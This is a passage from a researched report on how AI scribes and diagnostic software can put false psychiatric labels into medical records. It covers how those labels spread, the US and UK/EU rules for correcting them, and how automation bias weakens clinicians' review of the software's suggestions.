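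An invented detail can suggest a psychiatric problem even in a note about something else. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, August 2026) describes the case of Rebecca Green, who had agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. The urologist's letter to her family doctor stated that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green told Australia's ABC that she had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter could affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but couldn't establish exactly how the claim got there. It appeared to come from a dictation or transcription error, so the scribe is a likely but unproven cause.

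### Whether scribes lead to more diagnoses

The best study of psychiatric coding found fewer depression diagnoses with AI scribes. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Doctors recorded a depression code at 9% of visits with an AI scribe and at 12% of visits without any scribe in the same period. Yet the AI-scribed notes described more psychiatric symptoms, according to GPT-4o's ratings.

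Some of the gap in coding already existed, because 17% of the AI-scribe patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the others. After adjustment for this and other differences, the odds that a visit led to a depression code, an antidepressant or a mental health referral were still 17% lower with an AI scribe. Doctors may pay less attention to symptoms that software writes down for them, or the doctors who chose to use scribes may have differed from those who didn't. The study can't show whether the missing codes would have been correct.

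Other studies have found more diagnoses or higher billing. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. The extra diagnoses may have been real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out.

Payment systems give clinics and insurers reasons to want longer lists of diagnoses. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit, and more for a complex one, so a fuller note can justify a higher charge. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private plans a fixed amount per member, adjusted for how ill the member appears to be. This risk adjustment groups certain diagnoses into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each of which raises the payment. Doctors benefit only if their contract with the plan gives them a share of that payment.

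Risk adjustment also rewards more specific labels. Under Medicare's risk adjustment model for 2026 payments, moderate or severe major depression raises the payment, but mild or unspecified depression doesn't. The bereaved patient's F32.A code would earn her plan nothing extra. But if the software prompted her doctor to specify a severity, and the doctor chose "major depressive disorder, moderate", the plan's payment could rise. Some of these prompts improve the record, since severity matters for treatment, but all of them should appear only after a clinician has established the disorder.

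So far, the measured financial gains for clinics are small. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million visits at the University of California San Francisco in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. Doctors with access to an AI scribe billed about $3,044 more a year, partly because they saw 0.8 more patients a week. Insurers didn't reject more of their claims, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because an insurer can pay a claim without checking the diagnosis. Advisory Board (2026) reports that a study at several US institutions found only $167 in extra revenue per clinician a month.

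The analytics company Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports a larger increase at six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Among returning patients with mental and behavioural disorders, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose from 63.1% in 2021 to 72.6% in 2024. This rise should be interpreted cautiously because the analysis had no comparison group without scribes, the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, and the share rose for every other type of disorder as well.

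These results are broadly compatible, because the Massachusetts visits were annual check-ups. The basic charge for a check-up doesn't depend on complexity, so doctors had less to gain from adding diagnoses. A clinic should track its depression, bipolar and ADHD codes per 100 visits before and after it introduces a scribe, and preferably compare them with the rates for clinicians who aren't using one yet.

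### How US rules treat an uncertain diagnosis

The same words can produce different codes in a clinic and in a hospital. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* for the year that began on October 1, 2026, outpatient coders must not code a diagnosis the clinician has described as "probable", "suspected" or a "working diagnosis", and instead code whatever is certain, such as the symptoms.

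The opposite rule applies to inpatients leaving psychiatric, short-term, acute and long-term care hospitals. If the clinician's diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "possible" or "still to be ruled out", the coder must "code the condition as if it existed or was established". The reasoning is that investigating and starting to treat a suspected condition takes much the same care as treating a confirmed one. That makes sense for billing, but it means that a patient discharged with "possible bipolar disorder" gets the same kind of code as a patient with a confirmed diagnosis.

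The hospital rule applies to uncertainty that remains at discharge. If the psychiatrist suspected bipolar disorder on Monday and ruled it out on Thursday, the coder shouldn't record it, so software that collects diagnoses from admission notes has to check whether they were later ruled out. The same rule covers additional diagnoses. These can also affect payment, because Medicare's system for psychiatric hospitals defines comorbidity categories using lists such as CMS's *Summary of Changes FY2027 for Inpatient Psychiatric Facility Prospective System*.

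Hospital codes are a poor source for an outpatient problem list because they don't separate suspected cases from confirmed ones. If software imports the codes without checking the discharge summary, it records suspected disorders as established ones. A developer who trains a model on those codes has the same problem.

In an outpatient clinic, deleting "possible" from "possible depression" can change the code from a symptom to a disorder. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with signed notes across 62,811 note sections from many specialties. In 4,803 sections, clinicians' rewording introduced words such as "likely" or "possible" where the draft wording had none, and in 3,135 it removed all such words. This suggests that the drafts were too definite more often than too cautious, at least for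 the clinicians who edited them. The counts are rough because they included words like "if" and "or", which often have nothing to do with a diagnosis.

The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely". This may matter to the next clinician, but it doesn't change the diagnostic code, because both words express uncertainty. A clinic looking for coding errors should check for notes that no longer express any uncertainty.

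### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional status | Readers can see that nobody has confirmed the diagnosis | Someone has to confirm or remove it later |
| Marker of machine origin | The clinic can find every label that software proposed | Readers may ignore it if most notes carry one |
| Link to supporting evidence | Readers can check the patient's own words | The clinic has to keep sensitive recordings or quotations |
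| Expiry date | Old suggestions get a second look | Reviews take time, and a real diagnosis may lapse |
| No automatic writing to the problem list | Unreviewed labels stay off the list that later clinicians see first | Clinicians have an extra step and may forget to add real conditions |

Banning software from entering diagnoses in the record automatically is the best place to start, because it takes clinicians only a few extra seconds per diagnosis. Dai and colleagues recommend disabling "auto-accept" and requiring clinicians to actively review diagnoses and billing details. The ban should also cover encounter diagnoses and claims, or an unreviewed label could still reach the insurer. It won't help much if clinicians approve every suggestion without reading it.

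Marking a diagnosis as provisional is technically easy, because FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a field that distinguishes provisional, confirmed and refuted conditions. The clinic should check that other systems display this field, since a hospital that receives only the code will see a firm diagnosis. Keeping a diagnosis provisional may also have a financial cost, because an outpatient claim can't include the suspected disorder and some insurers may not pay for therapy with a symptom code alone.

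When software proposes a diagnostic label, a useful marker in the record includes the software version, who accepted the label and what they changed. Readers learn almost nothing from "AI-assisted" at the bottom of every note. With the more detailed marker, a clinic that learns of a faulty update can search for the patients it affected. The marker should stay after a clinician confirms the diagnosis, but the confirmation should be at least as prominent, so that colleagues don't dismiss a sound diagnosis because software suggested it.

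A link to the evidence would show the bereaved patient's words, "really low for about three weeks, since Mum died", beside the suggested depression code, making the mismatch easy to see. In Green's case, a recording might have settled where the mushrooms came from. But GAO notes that some products don't store recordings or transcripts, and keeping them creates privacy risks that are especially serious in psychiatry. Saving only the relevant sentence is a reasonable compromise, though it can't show what the doctor failed to ask, such as whether a patient with low mood had ever had mania.

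Expiry dates suit provisional labels better than confirmed ones. When a label expires, the system should keep it, mark it as overdue and prompt a clinician to review it. If the system deleted a correct bipolar diagnosis, another doctor might prescribe an antidepressant alone, which can trigger mania in some patients. If software adds 200 provisional labels a month and each takes three minutes to review, clinicians will need 10 hours a month for reviews.

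With all five safeguards, the bereaved patient's problem list would stay unchanged. Her encounter diagnosis would be bereavement and low mood, and her note might add "possible depression, suggested by software, not confirmed, review in four weeks", with her own sentence beside it. Dai and colleagues also recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed notes. For these audits, a clinic needs patients' consent to keep a sample of recordings, and its supplier's product must be able to store them.

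## What a wrong diagnosis does once it is recorded, and how to correct it

Safeguards will miss some false labels, which can then stay in a patient's record for years. Almost all the research on what happens next concerns diagnoses made by people. For software, there are a few documented cases, none of them clearly psychiatric, and a 2010 study of problem lists that a computer compiled from bills and prescriptions.

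### How a label spreads and why it stays

A false diagnosis can have effects even when a human reviewer notices it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. It also included drug doses and named the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The invitation presumably followed from that entry. The man learned of the false diagnosis only because a nurse questioned it at a routine blood test.

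Clinicians may copy a false statement from one note into the next. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes written at Penn Medicine, a US health system, from 2015 to 2020. They counted text as copied if the same ten words in a row had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all text was copied, and 45.9% of the copied text came from a different author. They warn that copying can spread an error until there are too many copies to correct. But they did not measure how much of the copied text was wrong, and most of it is presumably true.

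Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, looked for errors in 173 notes by trainee doctors in an intensive care unit. The copied text contained 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as a drug missing from the treatment plan, which have little to do with false labels. The other 201 were statements that were wrong or out of date, slightly more than one per note. A single reviewer judged the notes. Intensive care patients also change from hour to hour, so the rate in a psychiatric clinic could be quite different.

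Old diagnoses stay on problem lists even if nobody copies them. *Checking the Box* (2025) used records of 892,329 visits to 24 US community health centres. Acute sore throats stayed on the list for a median of 343 days and urinary tract infections for 443. Many record systems have a box for clinicians to tick when they have reviewed the list. Sore throats stayed on the list longer when someone had ticked the box (371 days) than when nobody had (302.5 days). A year-old entry for a sore throat is obviously out of date, but a false bipolar label doesn't look odd even after ten years because bipolar disorder is usually lifelong.

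Even so, a clinician who trusts the problem list will usually be right. *Accuracy of the electronic health record’s problem list in describing multimorbidity* compared the lists of emergency patients who had heart failure with the rest of their records. For the ten most common conditions, between 88% and 100% of the entries were correct. The list showed depression for only 51% of the patients who had it, so missing diagnoses were a bigger problem than false ones. (The comparison would miss some false labels, though. If a false diagnosis had already spread to the notes, the list and the notes would agree.)

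A wrong diagnosis can spread when providers share records. In KevinMD's *When records are wrong, patients are at risk* (2021), a patient describes discovering that her chart listed a blood disorder she didn't have. She never learned how the error got there, and by the time she tried to correct it, it was also in the records of several practices and hospital systems.

Insurance claims can also feed a diagnosis back into clinical records. In *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list*, Poissant, Taylor and colleagues (2010) tested Canadian software that built a problem list for each patient from the claims and prescriptions of all the patient's doctors. Doctors using the system judged 69,135 entries, 32% of the total, and rejected 41% of those as invalid. They rejected 27% of the entries from their own data and 55% of those from other doctors.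 Some rejected entries may have been real conditions that had cleared up. Any errors among the entries nobody judged stayed on the list.

None of these studies followed a false psychiatric label from one provider to the next, so it is unknown how often such labels spread. Based on the figures on copying and problem lists, however, a label will probably survive unless someone deliberately removes it.

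### Medication and missed physical illness

*Is Bipolar Disorder Overdiagnosed?* describes a study of 700 psychiatric outpatients in Rhode Island who were given the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, between 2001 and 2005. Fewer than half of those who said a professional had previously diagnosed them with bipolar disorder turned out to have it. Despite the paper's title, most of these errors were misclassifications rather than overdiagnosis. The patients reported their earlier diagnoses from memory, and some may have misunderstood what a doctor told them.

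A false bipolar label can lead to unnecessary drugs. Lithium, a standard treatment, can harm the kidneys and thyroid, and patients who take it need regular blood tests. It is unclear how many people take it because of a false label. Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often record errors of any kind affect treatment. In a poll of 1,800 adults, 23% said they had noticed an error or a gap in their records. Of those, 9% said their records listed a condition they didn't have, and 10% said they had received incorrect or inappropriate medication. Each group is about 2% of all the adults polled. The poll didn't check the records or link the wrong medication to the false conditions specifically.

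Clinicians sometimes record a diagnosis to justify a drug. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents With Schizophrenia* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, reviewed 40 inspections of nursing homes, which LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, dates to 2018–2021. Some medical directors had diagnosed schizophrenia to justify prescribing antipsychotics. The diagnosis also improved the homes' star ratings because, as HHS OIG explains, the government's measure of antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia. These diagnoses were made by people, but software that infers diagnoses from prescriptions can easily make the mistake of treating a prescription as independent evidence for a doubtful diagnosis.

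A psychiatric label can also delay the diagnosis of a physical illness if a clinician attributes a physical symptom to the recorded mental disorder, such as chest pain to anxiety. This is called diagnostic overshadowing. *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process* (Shefer, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 18 doctors and 21 nurses from four UK hospitals, who described misdiagnoses and delays of varying seriousness. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022) reviewed 25 publications and concluded that overshadowing probably contributes to the higher death rate among people with mental illness.

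The interviews are good evidence that overshadowing happens, but they can't show how often. They also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the illness, since a severely agitated patient may be hard to examine whatever the record contains. A false label should cause at least some of the same harm, because a doctor reading the chart can't tell that it is false.

Software that reads the record might also wrongly attribute physical symptoms to the recorded mental health diagnosis. The closest evidence is from *Artificial Intolerance*, which tested stigmatising language by varying the wording of notes, so it doesn't show what effect a false diagnosis alone would have.

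### Effects outside the clinic

In Healthwatch England's poll, 13% of those who had noticed an error or gap said it had caused harm outside healthcare. One person had trouble claiming a disability benefit because part of their record was missing. A false label can also cause problems with insurance. In the US, life and disability insurers can generally refuse cover or charge more because of a past diagnosis, although most health insurers can't. US aviation rules deny an ordinary pilot's medical certificate to anyone with an established history or clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder, but the regulator can make exceptions. A pilot with a false label would have to prove it was wrong before flying again.

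In custody disputes, a court may consider a parent's mental health. One participant in the interview study *Although I’m mentally ill* (2026), who had diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse, felt that people in the courts and the youth welfare office treated them differently as soon as the diagnoses came up. This is one person's impression, and the diagnoses may have been correct.

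The only measured outcome of this kind concerns disability payments. According to Medical Xpress (2010), patients from the Rhode Island research whose bipolar diagnosis the SCID hadn't confirmed were more likely to have received such payments, and for longer. *Psychiatric Diagnoses in Patients Previously Overdiagnosed With Bipolar Disorder* (Zimmerman, Ruggero and colleagues, 2010) reports 82 such patients. The label may have helped them qualify, but people too ill to work also see more doctors and so have more chances to be misdiagnosed. If the payments did depend on the label, correcting it could cost the patient money.

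### Labelling theory and Rosenhan's study

Sociologists have argued since the 1960s that a psychiatric label can itself cause harm. In *Being Mentally Ill* (1966), Thomas Scheff proposed that other people's reactions to someone's odd behaviour push that person into a lasting role as a mental patient. Walter Gove objected that most people who get the label are already ill, and that treatment usually helps them more than the label harms them.

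The most famous support for Scheff's side is the psychologist David Rosenhan's *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973). It reported that eight healthy people had gone to twelve US hospitals and complained of hearing voices that said words like "empty" and "thud". The hospitals admitted them every time, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Once admitted, the pseudopatients stopped pretending, but they stayed for an average of 19 days, and most left with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission". Rosenhan concluded that the label had affected how staff interpreted everything the pseudopatients did, so that even taking notes looked like a symptom.

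Robert Spitzer, who later led the writing of DSM-III, published a detailed critique of Rosenhan's pseudopatient study in 1975. He argued that doctors have good reason to believe a patient who reports hallucinations, and that someone who faked a physical symptom would probably get a wrong diagnosis too. He also pointed out that hospitals hardly ever described real patients with schizophrenia as "in remission" at discharge. The use of this phrase for the pseudopatients suggested that the psychiatrists had noticed they no longer had symptoms.

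The journalist Susannah Cahalan later raised more serious doubts about the study in *The Great Pretender* (2019). She obtained the hospital record of Rosenhan, who had been one of the pseudopatients. He had told the doctors about much more than the voices, including suicidal thoughts. Cahalan also identified one other pseudopatient and a man whose favourable account of his stay Rosenhan had left out of the results. She could not trace the other six pseudopatients and came to suspect that some of them didn't exist. The study greatly influenced psychiatry, but it shouldn't be used as evidence of how often labels are wrong or how long they last.

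A more modest version of labelling theory has held up better. Bruce Link and colleagues argued in 1989 that a label can do harm without causing mental illness. Most people grow up believing that others look down on psychiatric patients. When they get a diagnosis, they expect rejection, so they hide it or avoid people, and can lose friends, work and confidence as a result. Some come to believe the stereotypes about themselves, which is known as self-stigma. A meta-analysis by James Livingston and Jennifer Boyd (2010) found that people with more self-stigma had less hope, lower self-esteem and more severe symptoms. However, most of the underlying studies measured people at only one point in time, so severe symptoms could cause self-stigma as well as result from it.

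A diagnosis can also be a relief. Someone who has blamed herself for years of chaotic spending and lost jobs may be glad to learn she has a treatable disorder, and the label may bring therapy, time off work and contact with people who have been through the same thing. In a 1997 study of people at a programme for serious mental illness, Sarah Rosenfield found that life satisfaction was higher among those who received more of the services they needed and lower among those who perceived more stigma.

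A patient with a false label can suffer the same stigma as one whose label is correct, but she is treated for a disorder she doesn't have. She may still be relieved to have a diagnosis, and removing it could feel like being told that nothing was ever wrong. A clinician who removes a bipolar diagnosis should therefore explain what the patient has instead and make sure she doesn't lose support she still needs.

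### Finding the error and reassessing the patient

Patients find many of the errors in their records. Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) surveyed users of Sweden's national patient portal for *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*. Of the 3,131 who had received mental health care, 51% had found an error, compared with 36% of other patients. About 41% of the mental health patients who found a problem did nothing about it. In another survey, *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, 55% took no action and 25% mentioned the problem at their next visit. Both surveys covered only people who read their records online and chose to respond, and some of the "errors" may have been correct entries they disliked.

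Patients have also caught errors made by AI scribes. A health professional quoted in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) noticed a misdiagnosis in the summary of her own appointment and found it traumatic to be told afterwards that it was a typo. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage, after the scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination". Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

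A clinic can't rely on all its patients being as alert as these, so it should also search its records for labels that look unsupported, such as a bipolar diagnosis in someone whose notes never describe a manic or hypomanic episode, or one that first appears in a scribe's draft. If a patient challenges a label, staff should mark it as disputed immediately so that nobody prescribes based on it before the dispute is resolved.

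The next step is to trace the label to its earliest appearance. If the only basis is a line about a relative's illness, a short conversation may settle the matter. If a clinician did once make the diagnosis, the patient needs a full reassessment, preferably by someone who wasn't involved. The assessor should ask in detail about past episodes and, with the patient's permission, talk to someone who knew them at the time. *Classification of bipolar disorder in psychiatric hospital* points out that people often think of their manic symptoms as normal and don't report them.

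Removing a correct label would be a serious error too. *Overdiagnosis of Bipolar Disorder* cites estimates that doctors mistakenly diagnose major depression in 10% to 40% of people with bipolar disorder. If lithium has kept a patient well for years, she may look as if she never had the disorder. She shouldn't stop taking it while the clinic investigates, since stopping lithium suddenly can bring on mania. If the reassessment doesn't settle the question, the clinic should record the diagnosis as "unconfirmed", with the evidence on each side.

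### What patients can require

In the US, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients a right to request an amendment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) allows a provider or health insurer to refuse on four grounds:

- It didn't create the entry, unless the patient gives a reasonable basis to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it.
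- The entry isn't part of the "designated record set", which broadly means the records used to make decisions about the patient.
- The patient has no right to inspect the entry. This covers a therapist's separately kept psychotherapy notes, but a diagnosis in the main record doesn't count as one.
- The entry is accurate and complete.

If a hospital imported a false diagnosis from a clinic, it can send the patient back to the clinic because the clinic created the entry. The patient should therefore normally start by asking the clinic to correct it.

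Article 16 of both the UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The UK details below come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the EU rules on these points are much the same.

| | US (HIPAA) | UK and EU (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the request | The provider may ask for it in writing, with a reason | Spoken or written |
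| Time limit | 60 days, plus 30 if the provider explains the delay | One month, plus two if the request is complex |
| People the provider must tell | Those the patient names, and those it knows have the entry and might rely on it to the patient's detriment | Everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| If the provider refuses | The patient can add a statement of disagreement, which goes out with later disclosures of the entry | The patient can complain to the regulator or go to court |

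Neither system normally erases the original entry. HIPAA requires the provider only to identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it. The official commentary on the rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, includes an expert group's advice to add to a record without deleting or altering what is already there. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* tells staff to keep the original readable, because other clinicians may have relied on it and may need to explain their decisions. It also warns that altering a record after someone has requested a copy of the whole record can be a criminal offence, so staff should supply the copy first.

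Past clinical opinions are the hardest entries to change. If a GP diagnoses an illness and later tests rule it out, the ICO considers that the record should usually show both the original diagnosis and the final findings. *Your right to get your data corrected*, the ICO's newer advice to the public, also treats such a record as an accurate account of what the doctor thought at the time, provided that it makes the current findings clear. If the doctor still stands by a diagnosis that the patient disputes, NHS England tells staff to leave it unchanged and let the patient add a note of disagreement. Nelsons' *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records* reports that a tribunal judge said the ICO can require the correction of an actual error, such as a wrong date of birth, but can't make a doctor amend a medical opinion.

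Under EU law, whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate couldn't use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day. A candidate could object if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. By the same reasoning, the record of a psychiatrist's mistaken opinion may be accurate if it shows what the psychiatrist thought, but a diagnosis filed under the wrong patient is inaccurate.

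These rules are hard to apply to a label invented by software. If an AI scribe wrote "bipolar disorder" and the psychiatrist never believed it, the entry records nobody's opinion, and the patient has a strong argument that it is a factual error. The provider could reply that the psychiatrist adopted the diagnosis by signing the note. A record of what the software proposed and what the clinician changed would help to settle the dispute, which is another reason to keep one.

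### Following one false label through five copies

Suppose a patient in the US tells her psychiatrist that her sister has bipolar disorder. An ambient scribe writes "history of bipolar disorder" in the draft note and suggests F31.9, the code for bipolar disorder, unspecified. The psychiatrist signs the note, and the diagnosis goes onto the clinic's problem list. Over the next year it is copied to five other places. When the patient notices, the clinic agrees the diagnosis is wrong and corrects the problem list.

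| Copy | Does correcting the problem list reach it? | What else the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's online portal | Yes, if it displays the current list | Check that the change appears |
| A colleague's later note, which repeats the phrase | No | Add a correction to that note |
| The problem list of a hospital that imported the diagnosis | Usually not | Notify the hospital, which must then amend its own record |
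| The health insurer's claims history | No | Notify the insurer and submit a corrected claim |
| A dataset that a developer uses to train a diagnostic model | No | Ask the developer to correct or remove the entry, if it can still identify the patient |

Removing the diagnosis from the list corrects only one of its five copies. The psychiatrist's original note also needs to be corrected, or the next person to read it may put the diagnosis back on the list.

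Under HIPAA, the hospital and the insurer must amend their records once the clinic informs them of the correction. But the duty to inform others applies only to the organisation that accepts the patient's request, so the hospital doesn't have to pass the correction on. If it had already sent the label to a rehabilitation centre, the centre might never hear about the mistake. The patient should therefore ask each organisation where it sent her information and give the clinic a full list. The list should include any life insurer, employer or court that has seen the diagnosis. HIPAA doesn't generally require them to amend their files, but the clinic must make reasonable efforts to send them the correction if she names them as needing it.

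In England, a shared care record can make a wrong diagnosis easier or harder to correct. According to NHS England, if other organisations can only view a provider's entry, that provider makes the correction. If they all write to one system, they have to agree in advance who handles correction requests.

The notice should be specific, because a busy hospital clerk can't act on "Record updated." A better version would be: "The entry 'bipolar disorder' dated 4 March is wrong. It referred to the patient's sister. Please remove it from the active problem list and confirm that you have done so." The clinic should keep the confirmations and check the portal and one or two outside records a few months later, because an automatic import can restore a removed diagnosis.

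### Keeping the label out of other software

Software that reads the patient's whole record is the most likely to bring a wrong label back. If the original note still contains "history of bipolar disorder", an LLM that summarises the chart for the next appointment may suggest the diagnosis again. Deleting the entry from the problem list won't prevent this, and could make the software flag the diagnosis as missing. It is safer to mark the diagnosis as refuted in the coded record and add a plain sentence beside the original text, such as "The patient doesn't have bipolar disorder; her sister does."

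Software could drop the negative even from that sentence, as the scribe did with "null demyelination". After a correction, someone should run the clinic's summarising and coding tools on the record and read the results. The clinic should also recalculate any stored risk scores that used the label, and delete old summaries that staff could still open or copy.

A developer can correct a wrong diagnosis in its training data if its copy still identifies the patient or uses a code that someone can match to her. If the data has been fully anonymised, nobody can find her entry to change it, and neither HIPAA nor the GDPR gives her a right to have it changed. Contracts should therefore require developers to accept corrections for as long as they can match records to patients, and to use the corrected data whenever they retrain.

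One false label among thousands will barely affect a model, so retraining it immediately for a single patient would achieve almost nothing. But if a faulty scribe update added 300 false bipolar labels to a dataset with 1,200 correct ones, a fifth of the bipolar cases the model learned from would be wrong. The developer should then retrain the model on corrected data and test it again, and the clinic should check the patients the faulty version labelled.

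## Making human review catch errors

Most clinics that use diagnostic software rely on a clinician to catch its mistakes before a label reaches the record. This works only if the clinician notices the mistake and is willing to overrule the software. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, makes both less likely. Researchers first described it in aviation, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission and omission.

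In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a psychiatrist might accept a suggested label of major depression even though the patient has just described a week of hardly needing sleep. In an omission error, the clinician fails to do something because the software didn't prompt it. If the software doesn't suggest bipolar disorder, the psychiatrist may not ask about mania. Checking only the labels that the software proposes misses patients it wrongly leaves unlabelled.

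### How psychiatrists respond to wrong advice

The most relevant experiment tested the choice of a drug, not a diagnosis. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to pick antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases: five with no advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a poor one. The researchers chose the advice themselves but told the clinicians that machine-learning models had produced it. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had already scored the drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

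| Advice shown | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect (all versions) | 0.299 |
| Incorrect, with details from the patient's history as an explanation | 0.262 |

The small gain from correct advice could have been due to chance, but the loss from incorrect advice was statistically significant. Although two thirds of the advice was correct, the gains and losses cancelled out, and clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, compared with the 0.667 they would have scored by always following the software.

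Explanations didn't protect the clinicians from poor recommendations. The worst scores came when the software supported a poor recommendation with four details from the patient's history, perhaps because real details made the recommendation look well reasoned. However, the experiment doesn't show that this was worse than giving no explanation, which scored 0.298. Clinicians were also about as confident after bad advice as after good advice or none, so a clinic can't expect reviewers to feel unsure when the software misleads them.

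Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy and higher confidence. A clinician who rejects nearly all recommendations will miss the good ones as well as avoid the bad ones.

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists read summaries of notes about a depressed patient. They rated the summaries lower when they believed AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct. A reviewer who dislikes AI may still be poor at spotting its errors.

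### Wrong advice in other specialties

Larger effects have appeared in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 mammograms, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

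*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, so they should have known better than most doctors what LLMs get wrong. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

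Doctors given only error-free LLM advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice was confined to three of the six cases. If it did no harm on the other three, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The difference arose even though only about 70% of participants consulted the LLM, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports.

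The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. (KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted.) The training didn't prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group.

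*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' answers before and after they saw an LLM's answer. When the doctor was initially wrong and the LLM was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was initially right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the other 35.4% of cases.

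Citations made doctors more willing to follow the LLM, whether its advice was right or wrong. When a doctor judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The researchers didn't assign the supporting citations at random, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, a clinic shouldn't assume that adding references will help reviewers find mistakes.

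Withholding doubtful advice can lead to omission errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 62% of the time alone, 50% when the software showed them wrong predictions, and 55% when it withheld those predictions. But withholding them also led clinicians to miss more needed treatments, at least among those who hadn't used AI before. They may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance. Diagnostic software that abstains should therefore display a message that it hasn't assessed the patient, and the clinic should arrange an assessment.

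Clinicians don't accept every AI recommendation, though. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, found that people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and that experts were harder to mislead. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical model could not distinguish between notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot and notes by other doctors. This is reasonable evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they caught.

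### Trials in which software improved diagnosis

Several randomised trials, none of them in psychiatry, have found that doctors diagnose better with an LLM, so banning software to avoid automation bias would also remove this benefit.

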